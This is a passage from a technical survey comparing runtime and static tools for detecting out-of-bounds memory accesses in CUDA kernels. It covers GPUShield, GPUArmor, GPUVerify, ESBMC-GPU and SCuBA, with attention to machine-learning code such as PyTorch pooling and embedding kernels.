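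Lee and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with three arrays. Each thread uses its own number as the index into the first array, which is always in bounds, so the hardware can skip the check. For the second array, the kernel adds 2³² to the thread number, which always goes out of bounds, and the compiler reports the error at once. For the third, the kernel adds a number that the user types when starting the program. The compiler cannot know this number, so the runtime check stays.

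In `lud`, the matrix factorisation program, this analysis removed every runtime check. It removed 53.3% of the checks in a graph-search program and 49.4% in a clustering program, and added only tens of milliseconds to compilation. Graph programs benefit least because they often read an index from another array, whose contents are unknown at compile time.

Machine-learning code contains both kinds of access. A kernel that adds two tensors calculates its index from thread numbers, as `lud` does. An embedding lookup, which fetches the stored vector for each token in a prompt, reads the index from the input. Even in simple kernels, tensor sizes are often unknown until a request arrives, and GPUShield's compiler would then have to keep the check. A more capable analysis could prove the guarded adding kernel safe under its contract, and the host code could test the contract's precondition once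 per launch instead of once per access.

Runtime checks also help static analysis. A tool that only reports possible bugs gives the developer a false positive whenever it cannot prove that a correct access is safe. If the tool also controls runtime checks, it can instead keep the check on that access, which adds a comparison at runtime.

Removing checks is safe only if the analysis is sound. In PyTorch's adaptive average pooling, an overflowing 32-bit multiplication can turn a starting column of 32 into −32. An analysis that ignored overflow would conclude that the column always lies within the row and would remove the check that could catch the bad read.

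### What happens when a check fires

When a runtime check fires, it prevents the bad access but leaves the bug in the kernel. The operator learns that something went wrong, and often where, but the job is interrupted.

GPUArmor raises an exception that the host code can handle by ending the program or by reporting the error and continuing. GPUShield would stop the kernel immediately on a GPU that can do so precisely. On other GPUs, it would record the error, return zero for a bad read and discard a bad write.

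Stopping a training run at an out-of-bounds access is usually much better than corrupting the weights, because the last checkpoint is still sound. But if the same tensor shape comes up after the restart, the job stops again at the same kernel, so somebody has to fix the kernel or avoid the shape before training can continue. In inference, if prompts of a certain length make a kernel access memory outside its buffer, a user who sends one can stop a server that is handling many other users' requests, and an attacker could do so repeatedly.

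Continuing after the error keeps the server available, but the results may be wrong, depending on the bug. In the unguarded adding kernel, discarding the 24 surplus writes gives the correct answer. In the pooling kernel, an out-of-bounds read would return zeros, which the kernel would include in its averages as if they were real data.

A strict check can also stop a job over an access that did no damage. A checker with exact bounds for each PyTorch tensor would report the adding kernel's stray writes even when they fall into padding. The kernel is faulty, and the report may prevent corruption at another length, but an operator in the middle of a long training run might prefer to learn of the fault later.

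### Overruns inside one allocation

Like runtime checkers in general, all of these hardware designs are weak at catching accesses that leave their own array but stay inside its allocation. The LMI researchers rebuilt the cuCatch tests from their published description and included three overruns from one field of a structure into another. They judged that neither GPUShield nor LMI itself catches any of them. The GPUArmor paper likewise puts the detection rate for such errors at 0% for every hardware scheme it compares, including its own. Both assessments are based on how the designs work.

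The GPUArmor paper reports that overruns from one field into another make up only about 1% of the memory errors observed on CPUs. That figure understates the problem for machine learning, where ordinary overruns between tensors in a memory pool also stay inside one allocation.

| Scheme | Bounds it uses | Overrun between fields of a structure | Overrun between tensors in one pool allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
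| CuSafe | those of the buffer | probably missed | probably missed |
| GPUShield | those of each buffer passed to the kernel | missed | missed |
| LMI | the buffer's size, rounded up | missed | missed |
| GPUArmor | those of the allocation | missed | missed |
| WebGPU | those of the buffer | may go unreported | may go unreported |
| Futhark | the length of each array | does not arise | caught |

Shared memory has the same gap. LMI treats all the shared memory whose size the host code sets at launch as a single region, so it cannot separate two arrays placed there. The LMI paper nevertheless reports success on all six shared-memory tests in its comparison, so that score is probably weak evidence for kernels that divide up one buffer by hand.

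Tensors in a pool are the easier case to fix. GPUArmor creates its records in wrappers around CUDA's allocation functions, and similar wrappers around the framework's allocator could create one for each tensor. Its search tree could handle thousands of records. GPUShield would soon run out of buffer numbers on a system with 57-bit addresses, and LMI would have to round every tensor's size up to a power of two. CuSafe would need space for bounds beside each tensor, which is not always available in the pool.

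Even then, a checker would miss the overrun from the one-element bias view because the view has no allocation of its own. The checker could catch the error only if the program gave the kernel a pointer with narrower bounds. Capabilities allow this, but only if the framework narrows the bounds whenever it creates a view. In Futhark, every array slice has its own length, and the compiler checks accesses against it.

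## What did earlier static verifiers prove, and what did they leave out?

Researchers have analysed GPU kernels without running them since about 2010, but mostly to find data races rather than out-of-bounds accesses. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location without coordination and at least one of them writes. *The Design and Implementation of a Verification Technique for GPU Kernels* (Betts, Chong and colleagues, 2015) identifies data races and barrier divergence as the two classes of bug that make kernels harder to write correctly than sequential code. Barrier divergence occurs when threads of the same block reach different barriers, the points where they have to wait for one another. A kernel can be free of both bugs and still write past the end of its buffers.

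### Two threads instead of thousands

Betts and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft Research introduced GPUVerify in 2012. A kernel's threads can run in an enormous number of orders, and GPUVerify uses a method called the two-thread reduction to avoid exploring them. A data race always involves exactly two threads, so if no pair can race, the kernel has no races. GPUVerify therefore models one pair of threads and leaves their numbers as unknowns for a solver.

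Take the kernel that adds two arrays, with blocks of 256 threads. Thread *s* of block *p* writes to C[256*p* + *s*], and thread *t* of block *q* writes to C[256*q* + *t*]. A race requires two different threads for which

256*p* + *s* = 256*q* + *t*

Since *s* and *t* are both below 256, the two sides are equal only if *p* = *q* and *s* = *t*, which would make them the same thread. The solver therefore finds no solution for two different threads, and this covers all 523,776 pairs in a launch of 1,024 threads. The equation for an example in GPUVerify's *Basic Usage* guide does have a solution. The example runs eight blocks of 64 threads, and each thread writes to the element whose index is its number within its block, so thread 0 of block 0 and thread 0 of block 1 both write to element 0.

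The other threads may change data that the pair reads. To account for this, GPUVerify can assume that each read from shared data returns an arbitrary value, or that the values are arbitrary but both threads see the same ones after a barrier. Betts and colleagues proved the reduction sound under either assumption, but discarding the real values can cause false positives. For example, if each thread reads its write position from an array, the kernel is race-free only when those positions all differ, and GPUVerify no longer has the information needed to prove that they do.

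The first version proved 49 of 70 test kernels correct without human help, but it checked for races only within a block. A later version also checked for races between blocks and verified all 162 kernels in a larger collection, some with annotations the researchers wrote by hand.

Faial, a race verifier from 2021, keeps only a kernel's access pattern, the indices each thread reads and writes between consecutive barriers. It represents a loop by the range of its counter, so it needs no limit on the number of iterations. A solver then checks whether the patterns of two threads can overlap. Its developers reported that it verified more real kernels than earlier tools. An access pattern is also most of what a bounds check needs, but Faial's proofs cover only data races.

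### One thread and the size of the buffer

An out-of-bounds access involves a single thread, so in one respect it is easier to analyse than a data race. The solver models one thread with an unknown thread number and checks whether its index can reach the length of the array. If the index comes from memory, the analysis also needs an assumption about what other threads may have written there.

The array's length is harder to obtain. It appears in the host code, where the program allocates the buffer, and may never reach the kernel. A race verifier can work without it, because whether two indices are equal does not depend on how long the array is. The unguarded adding kernel is therefore free of races under this analysis even when its arrays have 1,000 elements and the 24 surplus threads write past the end of C, since each writes to a different place.

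An example on GPUVerify's home page has the same gap. Each of the 64 threads in a block reads the array element at a given offset after its own and adds that value to its own element. GPUVerify finds a possible race in which thread 4 reads element 8 while thread 8 writes to it. In the corrected kernel, the threads read these values, wait at a barrier and then write. GPUVerify reports this kernel as verified, with no races, barrier divergence or failed assertions. But nothing in the kernel limits the offset. If the array has 64 elements and the offset is 1, thread 63 reads element 64, which is past the end of the array.

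GPUVerify does not check array bounds by default, according to its *Limitations* page, so a verified kernel may still behave unexpectedly if an access leaves its array. The words "by default" imply that users can turn the check on, and Pereira, Albuquerque and colleagues (2016) mention in *SMT-based context-bounded model checking for CUDA programs* that GPUVerify needs an additional option for it. The usage guide does not list such an option, but it does list `--kernel-arrays`, which lets the user state the size of each array that a kernel receives or leave it unspecified with an asterisk. A bounds check would depend on those sizes being right.

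Out-of-bounds accesses can also undermine the race proof. GPUVerify assumes that the arrays passed to a kernel do not overlap, because allowing for overlap leads to many false positives. On a real GPU, a thread that writes past the end of array C may overwrite an element of array B that another thread is reading. GPUVerify misses this race because it models B and C as separate.

### The rest of the host code

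GPUVerify lacks other information besides the length of the array. Bardsley, Donaldson and Wickerson (2014) write in *KernelInterceptor* that before running GPUVerify, a user has to collect from the program the source code of each kernel, the exact number of threads and blocks, and often limits on the kernel's arguments. They describe this work as laborious and error-prone for larger programs.

Their extension, KernelInterceptor, collects the information while the program runs. It was built for OpenCL, a language like CUDA that works on GPUs from several makers. They ran several demonstrations of the Bullet physics simulator for a few seconds each, and it recorded over a thousand launches of 44 different kernels. An example record contains the kernel's code, the thread counts and the value of its one numerical argument, but no buffer sizes.

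GPUVerify then proves that each recorded launch is correct for any order of the threads. The proof does not cover other thread counts or arguments, so, as with a runtime checker, the result depends on which inputs somebody tried. This matters because some kernels in the Parboil benchmark suite are free of races only for certain arguments. Bardsley and colleagues suggested generalising a proof by removing one recorded value at a time and verifying again. For one Bullet kernel, the proof still held after they removed both numerical arguments, but they kept the thread counts fixed.

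They also considered analysing the host code without running it, which would cover every possible execution. They expected more false positives, because a program may assume, for example, that its inputs are positive without stating this in the code. The analysis would then report an error for a negative input that never occurs.

### GKLEE and ESBMC-GPU

Two other tools did take the host code into account, and both could detect out-of-bounds accesses.

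GKLEE (2012) uses symbolic execution, which runs a program with unknowns in place of some inputs and uses a solver to find values that lead to an error. To limit the number of thread orders it has to check, GKLEE runs each thread up to the next barrier, records its reads and writes, and uses the solver to look for conflicts among them. If there are none, that one order can represent all the others. GKLEE searches for races but, according to Bardsley and colleagues, does not attempt to prove their absence. The user must choose which inputs to treat as unknowns. If the array length stays fixed at 1,024, GKLEE will miss the bug in the adding kernel, just as an ordinary test would.

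Pereira and colleagues, most of them at the Federal University of Amazonas in Brazil, built ESBMC-GPU by extending a tool for CPU programs, ESBMC. It uses bounded model checking, which searches for errors among all the states that a program can reach within a fixed number of steps. The analysis has three stages:

1. ESBMC-GPU replaces CUDA's functions with simplified C++ versions. `cudaMalloc`, which allocates GPU memory, becomes the ordinary C function `malloc`, so the tool keeps track of each buffer's size as it would for a CPU program.
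2. It turns the kernel's threads into CPU threads.
3. It unrolls loops up to a limit and goes through the possible thread orders up to a limited number of switches between threads. It converts each order into a formula, and a solver looks for input values that cause an error.

In the paper's main example, a kernel with two threads writes to an array of two elements. Each thread should write to the element that matches its number, but the programmer has added 1 to the index, so thread 1 writes to element 2, past the end of the array. ESBMC-GPU and GKLEE detect the overrun. GPUVerify misses it, as does PUG, a race verifier from 2010 that, like GPUVerify, relies on two threads. The paper's GPUVerify command has no bounds-checking option, so GPUVerify may have missed the overrun only because of its default setting. CIVL, a model checker for several parallel programming systems, checks array bounds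 but could not process the example because it did not recognise `threadIdx`.

ESBMC-GPU spent most of its running time checking different thread orders. The full benchmark set originally took 16 hours. Skipping orders that lead to the same result reduced this to three hours, and limiting the analysis to two threads reduced it to 811 seconds. Much of this work is unnecessary for detecting out-of-bounds accesses, because thread order matters only if an index or a condition depends on data that another thread writes. For example, thread 1 writes to element 2 whether it runs before or after thread 0.

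The two-thread limit also weakens bounds checks more than race checks. GPUVerify's two threads can have any number in the grid, but in the ESBMC-GPU experiments, the researchers replaced every launch with one block of two threads, numbered 0 and 1. In that launch, the unguarded adding kernel accesses only the first two elements of each array, so it looks correct for any length above one. The real overrun begins at thread 232 of the fourth block. Limits on loop iterations have a similar weakness, because a loop that runs too far usually goes wrong in its last iterations. GPUVerify's bug-finding mode unrolls loops only twice unless the user asks for more.

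Pereira and colleagues also configured ESBMC-GPU to assume that the GPU always has enough memory, so the tool could not have found the bug in `seam-carving`, the image program whose kernel reads from an invalid address after an allocation fails.

They compared the five tools on 154 programs, some correct and some with known bugs of various kinds.

| Outcome | ESBMC-GPU | GKLEE | GPUVerify | PUG | CIVL |
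|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program, no alarm | 60 | 53 | 58 | 39 | 23 |
| Bug found | 67 | 57 | 30 | 15 | 24 |
| Bug missed | 1 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| False positive | 3 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Program not supported | 23 | 22 | 49 | 82 | 104 |
| Total time in seconds | 811 | 128 | 147 | 12 | 158 |

ESBMC-GPU gave the right answer for 127 of the 154 programs (82.5%), and GKLEE for 110. The paper doesn't score out-of-bounds accesses separately, but they seem to have been a small part of the test. Of the nine bugs GPUVerify missed, seven were races and one was an array overrun. About two-thirds of the programs were short examples of CUDA features, and the same researchers assembled the test set and built ESBMC-GPU. Its score therefore probably overstates how well it would do on large applications.

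### Analysing NVIDIA's intermediate assembly

All of these tools work from a kernel's source code, which NVIDIA does not publish for cuBLAS and cuDNN. *Checking Memory Safety of CUDA Kernels* (Eleftheriou, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Crete, therefore analyses PTX, the intermediate assembly code that NVIDIA's compiler can produce before it generates instructions for a particular GPU.

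The tool translates PTX into the intermediate code of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, so that LLVM's existing analyses can find the loops. It traces each loop limit and array index back to the kernel's arguments and writes the results as inequalities for the solver Z3.

The thesis illustrates this with a kernel that adds 1 to each of *N* numbers. The compiler rewrites the loop to handle four numbers per iteration, with a second loop for any that remain. When *N* is 1,000, the main loop runs 250 times and moves its position in the array forward by four each time. The resulting inequality is

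0 ≤ 250 × 4 ≤ size of the array

This holds for an array of 1,000 elements and fails for a shorter one. The real sizes are unknown when the tool analyses the code, so the thesis proposes that the host code fill them in and run the solver just before each launch. The code is still analysed statically, but each result applies only to the launch whose sizes were used.

As described, the method cannot prove that a kernel is safe, because it accepts a kernel if the solver finds any values that satisfy the inequalities. In one of the pooling kernels that Eleftheriou analysed, the array index depends on three loop counters, and the solver may choose their values. The kernel therefore passes if a single combination stays in bounds, even if others do not. A proof of safety has to show that no combination goes out of bounds. The upper limit in that example is also one too high, because it accepts an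 index equal to the array's size.

The thread and block numbers cause a similar problem. In the examples they are fixed constants, which the tool would replace with real values at launch. But each thread has its own values, so checking one thread's values leaves the others unchecked.

Eleftheriou applied the tool to three average-pooling kernels from PyTorch and a matrix multiplication from NVIDIA's samples. It produced 13 constraints for each of two pooling kernels, 11 for the third and eight for the matrix multiplication. The thesis reports no bugs and no test on a kernel with a known overrun. The results show that a tool can extract such constraints from the PTX of real machine-learning kernels, but all four kernels have public source code, so the tool was still untested on closed libraries.

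### Was every earlier tool a runtime tool?

Static detection of out-of-bounds accesses in GPU kernels predates SCuBA, which Ghosh and colleagues presented in January 2026 as the first compile-time technique of its kind. SCuBA compares buffer sizes in the host code with indices in the kernel. They wrote that all existing detection tools work at runtime, which is wrong if taken literally. ESBMC-GPU found an out-of-bounds access without running the kernel ten years earlier, and CIVL listed array bounds among its checks. GKLEE is a less clear case because symbolic execution is a way of running the program. GPUShield, which the SCuBA paper classes with the runtime tools, has a compiler that reports overruns it can establish before the kernel runs. Eleftheriou describes Honeycomb (2023), which uses static analysis to check a kernel's memory safety when the program loads it.

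In discussing related work, the SCuBA paper mentions model checkers only for CPU programs and rejects model checking for GPUs because they run thousands of threads. It cites a 2011 paper on ESBMC, a tool that Pereira and colleagues later extended to CUDA. They handled the thousands of threads by analysing two.

GPUVerify considers arbitrary threads, but the user has to supply the buffer sizes. ESBMC-GPU obtains the sizes from the host code, but its published experiments covered only threads 0 and 1. The analysis in the thesis gets the sizes only at launch. None of these projects demonstrated a single analysis that derives the buffer size and the range of thread numbers from the source code, without assuming particular user inputs, and finds previously unknown overruns in existing programs. They also did not report finding an intra-allocation out-of-bounds access, the other kind of bug that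 SCuBA targets.

### Why machine-learning kernels were out of reach

In the five-tool comparison, GPUVerify could not process 49 programs, 39 of them because it does not accept host code. ESBMC-GPU could not handle 23 programs. Of these, 13 passed function pointers, structures or certain other kinds of argument to the kernel, and seven used a CUDA library such as the one for random numbers.

Structures are a particular obstacle for machine-learning code, which often passes a tensor to a kernel as a structure containing its address and dimensions. GPUVerify accepts such kernels, but it converts the structure into raw bytes and ignores any precondition about its fields, such as one stating that the tensor has at least as many elements as its length field indicates. The documentation recommends stating such a condition as an assumption inside the kernel instead.

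Loops are the main source of false positives in GPUVerify's default mode. To reason about a loop without limiting its iterations, the tool needs an invariant, a condition that remains true after every iteration. In a loop that fills an array, the invariant might be that the counter never exceeds the array's length. GPUVerify tries to infer invariants, but its documentation warns that alarms for kernels with loops are quite likely to be false. When the inferred invariants are too weak, the user has to supply better ones. One of the PyTorch pooling kernels in the Crete thesis has seven loops after compilation, so a developer might have to write several invariants for a single operator. VerCors, another verifier, doesn't require a fixed thread count but also depends on handwritten annotations.

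GPUVerify normally represents integers with a fixed number of bits, so they overflow as they do on the GPU. It can instead use mathematical integers of unlimited size. These are often easier for a solver to handle, but they never overflow, so the analysis would miss the wrapped index in PyTorch's adaptive average pooling.

ESBMC-GPU also can't follow a call to a CUDA function unless somebody has written a simplified version of that function. Pereira and colleagues compared their versions with NVIDIA's code and documentation by hand, but did not prove that the simplified versions always behave like the originals. To check a program that calls cuBLAS, they would have to describe how much of each buffer the library reads and writes without seeing its code. Analyzing PTX avoids this problem only when the PTX is available. NVIDIA's compiler can leave it out of the finished program, and a PTX analysis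 can't check a library that contains only machine code.

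## How can an analysis decide, before any run, whether an access can leave its buffer?

As the adding kernel showed, a solver that has formulas for the index and the buffer's length can decide, without running the kernel, whether an access can leave its buffer. SCuBA (Static CUDA Bounds Analyzer), which Ghosh and colleagues built at the Indian Institute of Science, derives the length from the host code and the index from the kernel. It found 30 previously unreported out-of-bounds accesses in six open-source programs. None of the six is a machine-learning program, and the published method does not cover several common features of machine-learning code.

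### Three kinds of constraint

SCuBA examines every instruction in a kernel that reads or writes memory. For each one, it gives the solver three kinds of constraint, and the access can go out of bounds only if all of them can hold at once:

1. The limits that CUDA places on thread and block numbers. In each dimension, 0 ≤ threadIdx < blockDim and 0 ≤ blockIdx < gridDim, where gridDim is the number of blocks.
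2. The out-of-bounds condition: index ≥ size.
3. Equations for how the program calculates the index, the size, blockDim and gridDim, plus any conditions that the host code states in an `assert`, a C++ statement that stops the program if a condition is false.

If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, SCuBA reports the file and line of the access. The values include an input that should trigger the bug. If the solver shows that no such values exist, SCuBA treats the access as safe. When every access passes this check, SCuBA treats the program as free of out-of-bounds accesses.

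The solver is CP-SAT, part of Google's OR-Tools, which accepts both integer and true-or-false variables. CP-SAT requires a finite range for each variable, so "any input" means any input within the ranges SCuBA sets, which the paper does not list. Some limit is unavoidable because programs often multiply one unknown by another, such as rows by columns, and no algorithm can solve every equation of this kind over unlimited integers.

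### From source code to equations

SCuBA first uses the compiler CGeist to translate the host code and the kernel into MLIR, an intermediate representation between source code and machine code. MLIR still shows separate arrays and how the program calculates each variable. Much of this information is lost in the finished program.

SCuBA then builds an expression tree for each size, grid dimension and index. The leaves are constants or unknown inputs, and the nodes above them are arithmetic operations. If the host code allocates `multiples * 512` elements and the user supplies `multiples`, the root is a multiplication and its two leaves are an unknown and the constant 512.

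SCuBA searches the host code for calls to `cudaMalloc`, kernel launches and asserts. It searches the kernel for arrays in shared and local memory and for the index of each memory access. It uses the launch to match host arguments to kernel parameters by position. For example, if the host code passes a pointer as the kernel's second argument, SCuBA attaches the size of that pointer's allocation to the kernel's second parameter, whatever its name.

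The trees also have to share their unknowns. MLIR gives every variable definition a unique identifier, so an input that determines both the array size and the number of blocks appears as the same unknown in both trees. If it appeared as two separate unknowns, the solver could assign 1 to the array size and 2 to the number of blocks, and report a bug that cannot happen.

The method relies on the observation that, in a correct CUDA program, the host code usually calculates the array size and the grid from the same input, and each thread calculates its index from its position in the grid. The cuFuzz experiments support this. When Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis fuzzed kernels separately from their host code, 10 of the 16 false positives arose because the fuzzer broke a link between the grid and the size of the data.

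### A fixed block size and a small array

The fluid simulation mentioned earlier shows what a missing link looks like. It comes from HeCBench, a benchmark collection from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its kernel reads from an array called `cubD`, and two settings, `Nelements` and `cubN`, determine the array's size. The host code always launches blocks of 16 × 16 threads, which gives these equations:

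index = 16 × threadIdx.y + threadIdx.x

blockDim.x = 16 and blockDim.y = 16

Neither thread number can exceed 15, so the largest index is 16 × 15 + 15 = 255. The solver only has to find settings that produce an array of 255 elements or fewer. When both settings are 1, the array has 24 elements, and 232 of the 256 threads in each block, those with indices from 24 to 255, read past its end.

The paper's sample constraint gives the size as `Nelements` × (`cubN` + 1)³, or 8 elements for the same settings, so it seems to be missing a factor of three. The array is too small with or without that factor.

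`Nelements` also determines how many blocks the host code launches, but that doesn't prevent the overrun, because the index into `cubD` depends only on a thread's position within its block. The bug affects only small problems. If the missing factor is three, setting `cubN` to 4 gives at least 375 elements, and no value of `Nelements` then causes an overrun.

### A launch that cannot overrun

Ghosh and colleagues contrast this with a program in which the user supplies a number *m*. The host code allocates 512*m* elements and launches *m* blocks of 512 threads, and each thread calculates its index with the usual formula:

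index = 512 × blockIdx + threadIdx

The largest block number is *m* − 1 and the largest thread number is 511, so the largest possible index is

512 × (*m* − 1) + 511 = 512*m* − 1

The largest index is always one less than the size, so the solver finds no *m* that allows an out-of-bounds access, and the kernel is safe without a guard. In the unguarded adding kernel, the array has *n* elements, but rounding up can add as many as 255 surplus threads, so an access can be out of bounds, for example when *n* = 1,000.

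Qt's coding rule checks that a kernel compares its subscripts with the array dimensions before using them, and it would presumably flag this kernel even though the kernel is correct. A kernel that compares its index with the wrong length might satisfy such a rule and still overrun its buffer.

### Why the last thread usually decides

In both programs, the last thread of a block accesses the largest index. Singh, Na and colleagues (2026) proved in *CuFuzz* when this holds in general. Their Georgia Tech tool, which is separate from NVIDIA's cuFuzz, translates kernels into CPU code for fuzzing and runs as few threads as it can to save time.

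Their theorem covers indices of the form

index = *M* × threadIdx + *N* × blockIdx + *C*

where *M*, *N* and *C* are the same for all threads. Programmers call such an index affine. If no conditional statement surrounds the accesses and any thread goes out of bounds, then so does at least one of four threads: the first or last thread of the first block, or the first or last thread of the last block.

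If *M* and *N* are both positive or zero, the first thread of the first block has the smallest index, *C*, so if any thread has a negative index, this one does. Likewise, the last thread of the last block has the largest index, so if any thread goes past the end of the buffer, this one does. If *M* or *N* is negative, the smallest and largest indices belong to other combinations of first or last thread and first or last block.

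The theorem does not hold for guarded accesses. Singh and colleagues give a kernel that checks whether the index is below the array length, then accesses the element at the next index. With an array of 1,023 elements and four blocks of 256 threads, the four corner threads have indices 0, 255, 768 and 1,023. The first three access valid elements, and the guard stops the fourth. But the thread with index 1,022, which is not a corner thread, passes the guard and accesses element 1,023, one past the end.

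A solver that treats the thread and block numbers as unknowns does not depend on the corners. Its constraints must include the guard, index < 1,023, and the out-of-bounds condition for the element the kernel accesses, index + 1 ≥ 1,023. Only an index of 1,022 satisfies both.

### Finding the borders inside shared memory

The same constraints work for arrays that share an allocation, as long as the analysis can determine where each one begins. SCuBA finds these starting points from the kernel's pointer arithmetic. Its main example is `sosfilt`, a signal-processing program that filters data in stages called sections. The host code sets the size of one shared-memory buffer at launch, and the kernel divides that buffer into three arrays.

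MLIR represents each division as an operation with a starting pointer and an offset. SCuBA records these offsets and subtracts each from the next to get the size of each array. For the last array, it subtracts the offset from the size of the whole buffer. With *S* sections and *W* numbers per section in the middle array, the layout is as follows:

| Array | Offset from the start of the buffer | Size |
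|---|---|---|
| `s_out` | 0 | *S* |
| `s_zi` | *S* | *S* × *W* |
| `s_sos` | *S* + *S* × *W* | the rest of the buffer |

The simplified code in the paper instead starts `s_sos` *S* × *W* from the beginning of the buffer. This is probably a mistake, because it would leave `s_zi` too short even for the program's correct accesses.

Each thread writes *W* consecutive numbers to `s_zi`, using a loop counter *i* that runs from 0 to *W* − 1:

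index = *W* × threadIdx + *i*

With one thread per section, the largest index is *W* × (*S* − 1) + *W* − 1 = *S* × *W* − 1, the last element of `s_zi`. The program is correct, so Ghosh and colleagues planted a bug by adding 1 to the index. With four sections and two numbers per section, `s_zi` has eight elements, and thread 3 writes to index 8 when *i* is 1, which is the first element of `s_sos`. Compute Sanitizer misses the write because the address is still inside the buffer, but the solver finds that the index can equal the size of `s_zi`.

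For local memory, SCuBA doesn't need to reconstruct the array borders because MLIR still lists a thread's private arrays separately. The compiler merges them into one allocation later.

The subtraction assumes that the kernel creates its arrays in the order they lie in memory. Otherwise, the difference between one offset and the next is not the size of an array. A kernel may also calculate a pointer to the middle of an array, for example to the start of a row. SCuBA would have to recognise that this pointer doesn't begin a new array, and the paper does not explain how.

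Ghosh and colleagues describe this method only for shared memory. Tensor views and memory pools create the same problem on a larger scale in global memory.

### Twenty test programs

Ghosh and colleagues ran SCuBA and Compute Sanitizer on 20 programs. They count each faulty memory access in the code separately, so one programming mistake can add several to the total.

| Programs | Number of programs | Out-of-bounds accesses | Found by Compute Sanitizer | Found by SCuBA |
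|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (`fluidAdvection`, `axHelm`) | 2 | 21 real | 0 | 21 |
| LU decomposition (a matrix factorisation) | 1 | 2 real | 0 | 2 |
| Graph processing | 3 | 7 real | 0 | 7 |
| Several arrays in shared or local memory | 4 | 15 planted | 0 | 15 |
| Small tests with simple overruns | 4 | 4 planted | 4 | 4 |
| Programs without known overruns | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 49 | 4 | 49 |

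SCuBA missed nothing and raised no false positives. Its analysis took between 8 milliseconds and 32 seconds per program, mostly in the solver. It also found every use-after-free error in a separate set of programs, as did Compute Sanitizer. These are good results, but the 30 real bugs have limited variety. Nineteen are in the fluid simulation, where the fixed block size may explain many of them. The three graph programs come from Indigo, a suite of small kernels written for testing program verifiers.

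Compute Sanitizer missed 45 overruns for two reasons. The 15 planted ones stayed inside one allocation, so the checker would have missed them with any input. The 30 real ones occur only with particular inputs, and the paper does not specify which inputs Ghosh and colleagues used, so those misses depend on the choice of inputs at least as much as on the checker.

The only bugs in the machine-learning programs were planted. There were three in `softmax`, which comes from llm.c, Andrej Karpathy's project for training language models in C and CUDA, and four in a matrix-multiplication program. Three matrix-copying kernels from Kaldi, a speech-recognition toolkit, had none. SCuBA can therefore analyse some machine-learning kernels, but it has not yet found an unknown bug in one.

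Only six of the programs have no known overruns, so only they directly test whether SCuBA accepts correct programs. They are the three Kaldi kernels, a sequence-alignment program, an image filter and a cellular automaton. SCuBA also did not flag the many correct accesses in the other programs. But a tool that raised false alarms on a third of all correct programs would have about a 9% chance of raising none on six picked at random.

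### Two tools and an LU program

NVIDIA's cuFuzz found an out-of-bounds read in a program called `lud`, which also performs LU decomposition. Every version of the fuzzer that ran checkers on the GPU code found the read in 4 to 17 seconds. If this is the bug that SCuBA found, it was easy to catch at runtime.

The two programs are at least closely related. SCuBA's version comes from Rodinia, a research benchmark suite, and cuFuzz tested the version in HeCBench. The change log of the University of Virginia's *Rodinia Benchmark Suite 3.1* dates that release to December 2015 and lists a March 2013 fix for an out-of-bounds access in another program.

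SCuBA's bug occurs only when the matrix size is not a multiple of 16. HeCBench's version also works in blocks of 16, and its only input is one integer. Both programs presumably process the matrix in tiles of 16 × 16 elements. In a matrix with 250 rows, the last tile would cover rows 240 to 255, but the matrix ends at row 249. Fifteen out of every 16 sizes would trigger such a bug, so a fuzzer that varies the size should find it almost immediately.

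It is probably the same bug, but Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis do not report its cause. They note that fuzzing the kernel alone found the read with a different trigger, so there may be more than one way to reach it. Singh and colleagues also fuzzed Rodinia's own `lud` for 12 hours and recorded one kernel crash. They list `lud` among the programs whose kernels accessed global memory out of bounds.

Benchmark users tend to choose multiples of 16, such as 256 and 2,048, so a bug like this can go unnoticed for years. Testing a few other sizes under Compute Sanitizer would probably have exposed it. Static analysis would be more useful after the repair, because it could show that no size fails, while fuzzing could only show that the sizes it tried didn't fail.

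### Guards and loop limits inside the kernel

The three kinds of constraint do not include guards, which are `if` statements in the kernel that limit the index. SCuBA's description covers how it collects asserts from the host code but not whether it uses guards. If it does not, the solver would still find *n* = 1,000, block 3 and thread 232 for the guarded adding kernel, and SCuBA would report a bug that the programmer has already fixed.

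Guards also take several forms, including early returns. cuFuzz found a bug in HeCBench's image filter `boxfilter`, which lacked a guard. The fix added a line that makes a thread return early if its index is greater than or equal to the image width. An analysis has to recognise that only threads with smaller indices reach the code after that line.

SCuBA reported no false positives, which suggests that its implementation handles at least some of these conditions. Kernels that copy matrices of any size, like those from Kaldi, normally need a guard. Similarly, the solver can prove that the index in the `sosfilt` loop is in bounds only if it has the constraint *i* < *W*. But Ghosh and colleagues did not test guards separately, and a kernel that moves the check into another function or stores its result in a variable might defeat the analysis.

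### Checks in the host code

Ghosh and colleagues define a legal input as one that the program does not exclude with constructs such as asserts. Many programs instead reject bad inputs with an `if` statement that prints a message and exits. For example, cuFuzz found a bug in HeCBench's noise generator `urng`, which used the sizes in an image file without checking them. The fix compares those sizes with the width and height and stops loading the file if they disagree.

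If the fluid simulation used an `if` statement to reject small settings, the program would be correct. SCuBA would have to account for that check to avoid a false positive, but the paper describes doing so only for asserts.

Asserts can also cause an analysis to miss overruns. C++ compilers drop them when the standard option `NDEBUG` is set, which is common for finished software. A proof that relies on an assert then no longer applies to the program users run. SCuBA's published procedure also adds every assert to one list, regardless of position. An assert that comes after a kernel launch can't protect that launch, but it could still make the solver rule out the input that causes the overrun.

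### Indices that the kernel reads from memory

The graph kernel described earlier, `pushNode`, takes its index from the user's graph. The constraints don't limit that value, so the solver can choose any number, and SCuBA reports an overrun.

That report is correct for a program that accepts any graph file without checking it. Ghosh and colleagues found similar patterns in the other two graph programs, so as many as seven of the 30 real bugs may occur only with malformed data. A developer whose files always come from a trusted converter might regard reports of those bugs as false positives.

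An embedding lookup in a language model has the same structure, because it uses token IDs as indices. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, normally produces only IDs that exist in the table. An analysis of the CUDA code doesn't have that information, and even a host-side loop that checked every ID would be hard to express as one constraint on the index. The analysis would probably flag such a kernel unless the programmer stated separately that the IDs are valid or the kernel checked each one at runtime.

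### Arithmetic that wraps around

Ghosh and colleagues do not discuss integer overflow. CP-SAT's integers do not wrap around, so SCuBA would have to model 32-bit arithmetic explicitly to account for overflow.

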